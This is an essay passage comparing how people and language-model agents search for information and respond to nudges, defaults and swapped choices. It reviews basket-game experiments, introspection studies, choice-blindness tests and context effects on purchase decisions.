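The drift-diffusion model takes the sequence of looks as given. Resource-rational models are meant to explain that sequence as the best procedure when each look takes time or effort. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, found that it is best to look at options whose estimated value is both high and uncertain. Another look is not worthwhile if the option is almost certainly bad or the person already knows its value. This policy explained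 reasonably well where people look when they choose between two or three items.

Resource-rational models are easier to apply to an agent than rational inattention models. Rational inattention assigns a penalty to information without specifying how the person obtains it. Resource-rational models assign the penalty to particular operations, such as a glance, and an agent's searches and tool calls are also separate operations that use resources.

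### The basket game

In 2023, Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths used a resource-rational model to predict how people would respond to nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented, in a game about baskets of prizes. The game uses a table in which each row is a type of prize with a points value, each column is a basket, and each cell contains the number of prizes of that type in that basket, from 0 to 10. The cells start hidden. The player can reveal them one at a time, usually losing 2 points for each, and then picks a basket. The score is the value of the prizes in that basket minus the points lost on reveals.

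In one example, the five types of prize are worth 1, 3, 8, 17 and 1 points. Two extra 17-point prizes add 34 points to a basket, but two extra 1-point prizes add only 2, so spending 2 points to look is often worthwhile in the 17-point row and almost never in a 1-point row. A player earns 150 points on average by picking at random without looking, and about 184 with the best strategy.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, turned the game into text for language models. The models received the table with question marks in the hidden cells and could call functions to reveal a cell or choose a basket. The researchers ran 300 to 340 games per model for each type of nudge and each style of prompt, and compared the results with the human data from 2023.

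Some games offered a default basket, which the player could accept or decline at the start. The default was always the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their points value. Other games suggested a randomly chosen basket, either at the start or after the player had made a provisional choice, and revealed that basket's largest cell for free. In games with highlighting, each reveal in one randomly chosen row deducted 1 point instead of the usual 3.

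### How the older models played

The 2025 preprint covers eight models, but only one of them, o3-Mini, was built to reason at length before answering. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose a basket without revealing any cells. GPT-4o Mini revealed many cells, often in multiples of five, which suggests it was uncovering whole rows or columns.

The researchers measured such differences with a statistic called $D$, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In suggestion games, GPT-4o Mini had a $D$ of 0.98, meaning that for some number of cells, the share of games in which people revealed that many or fewer differed from the model's share by 98 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku was close to people in these games, with a $D$ of 0.19, but its $D$ was 0.98 in the highlighting experiment, where it revealed very little. How a model searched in one version of the game therefore did not reliably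 predict how it searched in another.

Adding 12 games played by people to the prompt brought some models closer to human behaviour. GPT-4o's $D$ in the suggestion experiment fell to 0.12. But the researchers included only human games with at least one reveal, so the examples may mainly have taught the models to look at least once.

The table shows the results of the default experiment. The middle column is the share of games in which the player ended up with the default basket when the game offered one.

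| Player | Points, no default offered | Chose default basket | Points, default offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 88% | 174.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 146.5 | 99% | 179.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 143.0 | 100% | 179.5 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 100% | 179.5 |
| o3-Mini | 158.9 | 100% | 179.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 151.1 | 94% | 177.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 159.6 | about 90% | 175.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 100% | 179.5 |
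| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 163.0 | about 90% | 178.3 |

Without a default, GPT-4o Mini paid for so much information that it would have earned more by picking at random. With a default, it earned slightly more than people. Four models have the same score in the last column, presumably because all four accepted the default immediately in every game.

Accepting every default was a good policy in this game, and people who stopped to check gained nothing on average. The models accepted defaults more often than people did, but that isn't in itself a mistake. It would be a mistake for an agent to accept defaults without checking in a shop where the seller chooses them for its own benefit.

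Gemini 1.5 Pro had a different habit that its rate doesn't show. With the basic prompt, it always declined the default at the start and then often chose the same basket after playing on. Recording only the final choice would have missed this pattern.

The suggestions are a better test of judgement because the suggested basket was random. With six baskets, a player who ignored the suggestion would choose that basket about 17% of the time. People chose it in 37% of games with an early suggestion. Every model chose it more often than people did, from 62% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99% for Claude 3 Haiku. Some increase over 17% is reasonable because the suggestion comes with a free look at one cell, but all eight models earned significantly less than people in these games.

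Most models took late suggestions more often than people did, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-Mini took them in only 13% and 15% of games, compared with 34% for people. An agent can therefore be very responsive to a suggestion before it has chosen and resistant to one afterwards, even though a random suggestion is no better at one time than the other.

In the highlighting test, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), a journal version of the study, reports that people looked first in the cheap row 94% of the time when it held the most valuable prize and 57% of the time when it did not. In the second case, the rate was 83% for GPT-4o, 91% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper calls looking there first suboptimal, but the lower price could justify it. If the cheap row's prize is worth 12 points and the best prize 13, it may be worth starting in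 the cheap row to get three looks for the price of one elsewhere. The rates show that these models took less account of the prize than people did, but they don't show how many of the first looks were errors.

### The reasoning models added later

The journal version adds six newer models. The table gives their average points in games without a nudge and in a separate experiment where every player started with six cells already revealed. In the last column, three of those six cells were the ones that a resource-rational model of human players had selected as most useful.

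| Player | Default games, no default | Suggestion games, no suggestion | Highlighting games, equal costs | Six random cells revealed | Three selected cells revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 161 | 171 | 168 | 163 | 175 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 161 | 170 | 169 | 161 | 174 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 166 | 175 | 173 | 165 | 171 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 164 | 175 | 175 | 167 | 173 |
| o3 | 165 | 174 | 174 | 170 | 178 |
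| GPT-5 Mini | 160 | 170 | 168 | 168 | 178 |
| GPT-5 | 167 | 176 | 176 | 172 | 180 |

These models earned about as much as people or a little more. The last two columns distinguish using information well from simply obeying, because the revealed cells contain no recommendation and their number stays the same. All six models earned more when the cells were more informative. The older GPT-4o Mini scored between 130 and 138 points whichever cells it started with, so it apparently made little use of the better information.

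The strongest newer models were also less easily swayed. With standard settings, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people in their response to defaults, suggestions or highlighting. Gemini 2.5 Pro resembled people on defaults and suggestions, but when another prize was worth more, it still began in the cheap row 86% of the time. The smaller models behaved more like the older ones. GPT-5 Mini chose the default basket 99% of the time and, when another prize was worth more, began in the cheap row 95% of the time.

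Models that earned about as many points as people and responded similarly to nudges did not necessarily search the way people did. Across all 14 models, the number of cells revealed differed significantly from the human pattern in nearly every comparison. Cherep and colleagues also found that models often differed from people more in how they searched and responded to nudges than in how many points they earned, so an evaluation that recorded only points would make many of these models look more like people than they were.

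Reasoning seems to account for part of the improvement, since GPT-5 was easier to sway when it reasoned less. With minimal reasoning, it chose the default basket 99% of the time and took 64% of early suggestions, compared with 35% for people in the journal version. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all chose the default basket less often than people did. But in the default games, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run with low effort as with minimal effort, and over 100 times as much with medium effort.

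More reasoning does not protect against every nudge. When the cheap row was not the most valuable, extra reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to start there but Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) also reports mixed effects in agents that operate ordinary software interfaces. High reasoning made them much less susceptible to defaults but more susceptible to information about what other people do. This may be because defaults work mainly on agents that don't stop to think, whereas other people's behaviour gives a reasoning agent information to reason from.

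Another weakness of the comparison is that people had little to gain from playing well. They earned one cent for every 30 points, so a perfectly played game earned them only about a cent more than a random one. They may search more carefully when choosing a flat or a used car.

### Does a shared formula make attention human-like?

The choice rule of rational inattention looks much like the softmax function in a transformer's attention layer. Nguyen and Zhu suggest that this may explain reports of human-like bounded rationality in language models. They prove that the attention weights $w_i$ are the solution to an optimisation problem, in which a layer maximises

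$$\sum_i w_i\, q \cdot k_i \;-\; \tau \sum_i w_i \log w_i, \qquad \tau = \sqrt{d_k}$$

The first term is larger when more weight goes to tokens with high scores, and the second is larger when the weights are more spread out. The proof is correct, but it applies to any softmax, whatever the scores stand for. A program that turned scores for rain and sunshine into a weather forecast would solve the same problem. The shared formula does mean that in both cases a higher score brings a larger share, and that one parameter controls how sharply the shares respond to the scores.

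Rational inattention also contains the term $P(a)$, which ordinary attention lacks. For the shopper who was 60% sure of kettle A and had a cost of $\kappa = 2$, the theory predicts a 14% chance of buying B when B is better. A plain softmax of the same values would give 62%. A network could match the theory's prediction by learning scores that include $\log P(a)$, but the attention formula doesn't require it to.

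The two cost terms also penalise different things. In rational inattention, the penalty is for making choices that depend on the state of the world, while in the attention formula it is for concentrating the weights. A shopper who buys kettle A every time, regardless of the reviews, has an information cost of zero, because the choice doesn't depend on the state of the kettles. A layer that always puts all its weight on the same token gets the largest possible penalty, because the second term of the attention problem is then at its lowest value.

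A low attention weight also doesn't save the network any computation. Full attention scores every available token before it assigns any weights, so $\tau$ does not represent the effort of looking. Designs that do save computation, such as DeepSeek's indexer, do so by leaving tokens out. The choice rule also gives the probability of a final action, which an attention weight does not.

An agent's behaviour would be better evidence of rational inattention than its attention formula. Under the theory, doubling the value of every option has the same effect as halving the cost of information. If the better kettle were worth 2 instead of 1, the shopper with $\kappa = 2$ would choose it 73% of the time instead of 62%. Researchers could test this in the basket game by raising the value of the prizes, keeping the price of a reveal fixed, and checking whether the agent looks more and chooses better.

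### What people know about their own reasons

The classic argument that people don't know why they choose what they do comes from Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In its best-known example, as recounted in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people judged four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people explained their choice by nonexistent differences between the stockings.

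In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the faces and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for choosing a face they had rejected, a phenomenon called choice blindness.

Such a reason cannot be why the person chose the face, since the person didn't choose it. People can therefore produce a convincing explanation without having access to the real one, but this doesn't show that their explanations of choices they did make are usually false. The mechanism that invents a reason after a swap may be a fallback for when memory or preference is weak. One study of this question is titled *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables*. Its introduction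 also cites evidence that people have reasonable access to what drives their decisions.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately people can report what drives their choices. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for homes, or plot and dialogue for films. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated these weights by fitting statistical models to the choices, and correlated each participant's reported weights with the estimated ones.

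The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, they predicted 0.44 on average, and none predicted more than 0.80.

People might do this by observing their own choices, without direct access to their reasons. To check, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate estimates of the weights. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants' own. The participants evidently had information that their choices alone did not provide. It could have come from introspection or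 from beliefs they already held about themselves.

People were less accurate in reporting how they combined the attributes. When asked about three common shortcuts, such as considering only the most important attribute, between 35% and 47% correctly identified which ones they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no personality or ability measure reliably predicted it.

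These findings are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes for participants, told them to pay attention to how they chose, and then asked about those attributes. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were influenced by the position of the stockings, which nobody would think to list. A person could accurately report that size mattered twice as much as the kitchen and still not know that being on the right gave a home an advantage. A shopping agent could similarly miss the effect of the order of its tabs.

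### Swapping choices in people and models

Wu ran a choice-blindness test on people and language models. Fifty online workers compared pairs of AI-written answers, the kind of judgement that developers use to train models. After some choices, Wu showed the workers the rejected answer on the next page as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. The workers did not report 91% of the 200 swaps. Some of their justifications fitted the answer they had really chosen, so they may have remembered it but either not noticed the swap or not mentioned it.

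Wu then told 15 language models, in a calm tone, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. But each model's original choice and reasons were still in its context, so it could detect the error by rereading them. When the earlier reply contained only the chosen letter, acceptance rose significantly in four models, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost never accepted the claim.

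The paper's abstract presents the increase to over 50% as typical and concludes that models rely on matching text instead of monitoring themselves. The results for individual models are more mixed. They also don't establish that models are less choice-blind than people, because the human workers could no longer see both answers or a record of their choice and had to rely on memory, whereas the models could still see the record. A fairer comparison would give people a transcript or remove the models' transcript.

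Secretly changing a model's own text comes closer to the human experiment. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes replacing every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word while the model is still writing. In one run, Qwen2.5-72B found "rowboat" in its answer to a question about the days of the week, apologised for the mistake and explained what it had meant to say. In another, a smaller Qwen model attributed the odd word to the user. Like the people defending a face they had rejected, the larger model explained something it had not done. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

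### Which measures allow a comparison

The basket game allows the closest comparison, because people and models played with the same prizes, costs and baskets. The main differences were the incentives and the format, which was a clickable grid for people and a text table for models.

A rougher comparison is how accurately people and models report the weight they give each attribute. Morris and colleagues found scores of 0.57 to 0.86 for people. On nearly the same measure, Plunkett and colleagues found that models scored about 0.5, or 0.75 after training on accurate reports. People thus scored somewhat higher than models without that training. But the people had just made 100 choices that they could think back on, while the models had no such record and were reporting preferences instilled by fine-tuning. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that people know themselves better. People's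 scores do show that their reports are informative, but also that they need checking, as models' reports do.

People in Morris and colleagues' study had a clear advantage over outside observers, while the models Mayne and colleagues tested had only a small advantage over other models. The sizes of these advantages are not comparable, because Morris and colleagues scored estimates of attribute weights and Mayne and colleagues scored predictions of a model's next answer.

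### The same choice by a different route

Even when people and models choose alike, they may do so for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested this using a theory of human choice by Bordalo and colleagues, of whom Shleifer is one. According to the theory, people first decide what kind of purchase they are making. If it seems like a treat, they give more weight to quality, and if it seems like a practical errand, they give more weight to price. With weights $\alpha_Q$ and $\alpha_P$, a shopper buys the premium product when

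$$\alpha_Q\,(q_1 - q_0) > \alpha_P\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

where $q_1$ and $p_1$ are its quality and price, and $q_0$ and $p_0$ are those of the standard product.

Suppose a fancy jam has 2 more points of quality than a plain one and costs $3 more. If a shopper gives quality and price a weight of 1 each, the fancy jam's advantage is 2 − 3 = −1, so the shopper buys the plain one. If a farm shop makes the purchase feel like a treat and doubles the shopper's weight on quality, the advantage becomes 4 − 3 = 1, and the shopper buys the fancy jam. A language model might instead respond to the farm shop by adding 2 to anything premium, which gives 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 and leads to the same purchase. An experimenter can distinguish the two responses only by varying the jams, because one more point of quality would raise the fancy jam's advantage by 2 for the shopper but by only 1 for the model.

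The researchers therefore varied price, quality and context in about 140,000 choices between standard and premium products. The contexts included buying a treat after a small reward and making an ordinary purchase for no special reason. All 12 models chose the premium product more often in the treat contexts, on average more than twice as often as in the practical ones. The theory and earlier human studies predict a difference in this direction. Context mattered most for products that are neither clearly practical nor clearly indulgent, as the theory predicts for people who are unsure how to classify a purchase.

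The weights did not consistently change as predicted. The researchers estimated them for each combination of ten models and five types of context. In only 26% of combinations did the treat context make the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. In 12% it did the opposite on both, and in the remaining 62% only one of the two changed in the predicted direction. If each direction were a coin toss, both would match the prediction 25% of the time, so the theory predicted the full pattern barely better than chance.

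Reasoning did not reliably make the models more human-like either. When four Qwen 3 models reasoned before choosing, all four changed their weights as predicted only in the context that nearly stated which kind of purchase to make. Reasoning had inconsistent effects in the other contexts.

No people answered these questions, so the experiment compares the models with a theory of human choice. If the theory is wrong about people, the mismatch reveals little about how models differ from them. A model may also have read the context as information about what the user wants, since a user who mentions a treat has given a good reason to buy the better jam. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov conclude that the models' decision mechanisms are distinct from human ones, but a comparison without human participants cannot support a conclusion that strong. Their narrower conclusion, that making the same choices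 as people does not prove that a model decides the way they do, does not depend on the theory being right. For example, a shop owner who used a language model to simulate customers might correctly predict that a farm shop sells more fancy jam but wrongly predict how many customers a price rise would drive away.
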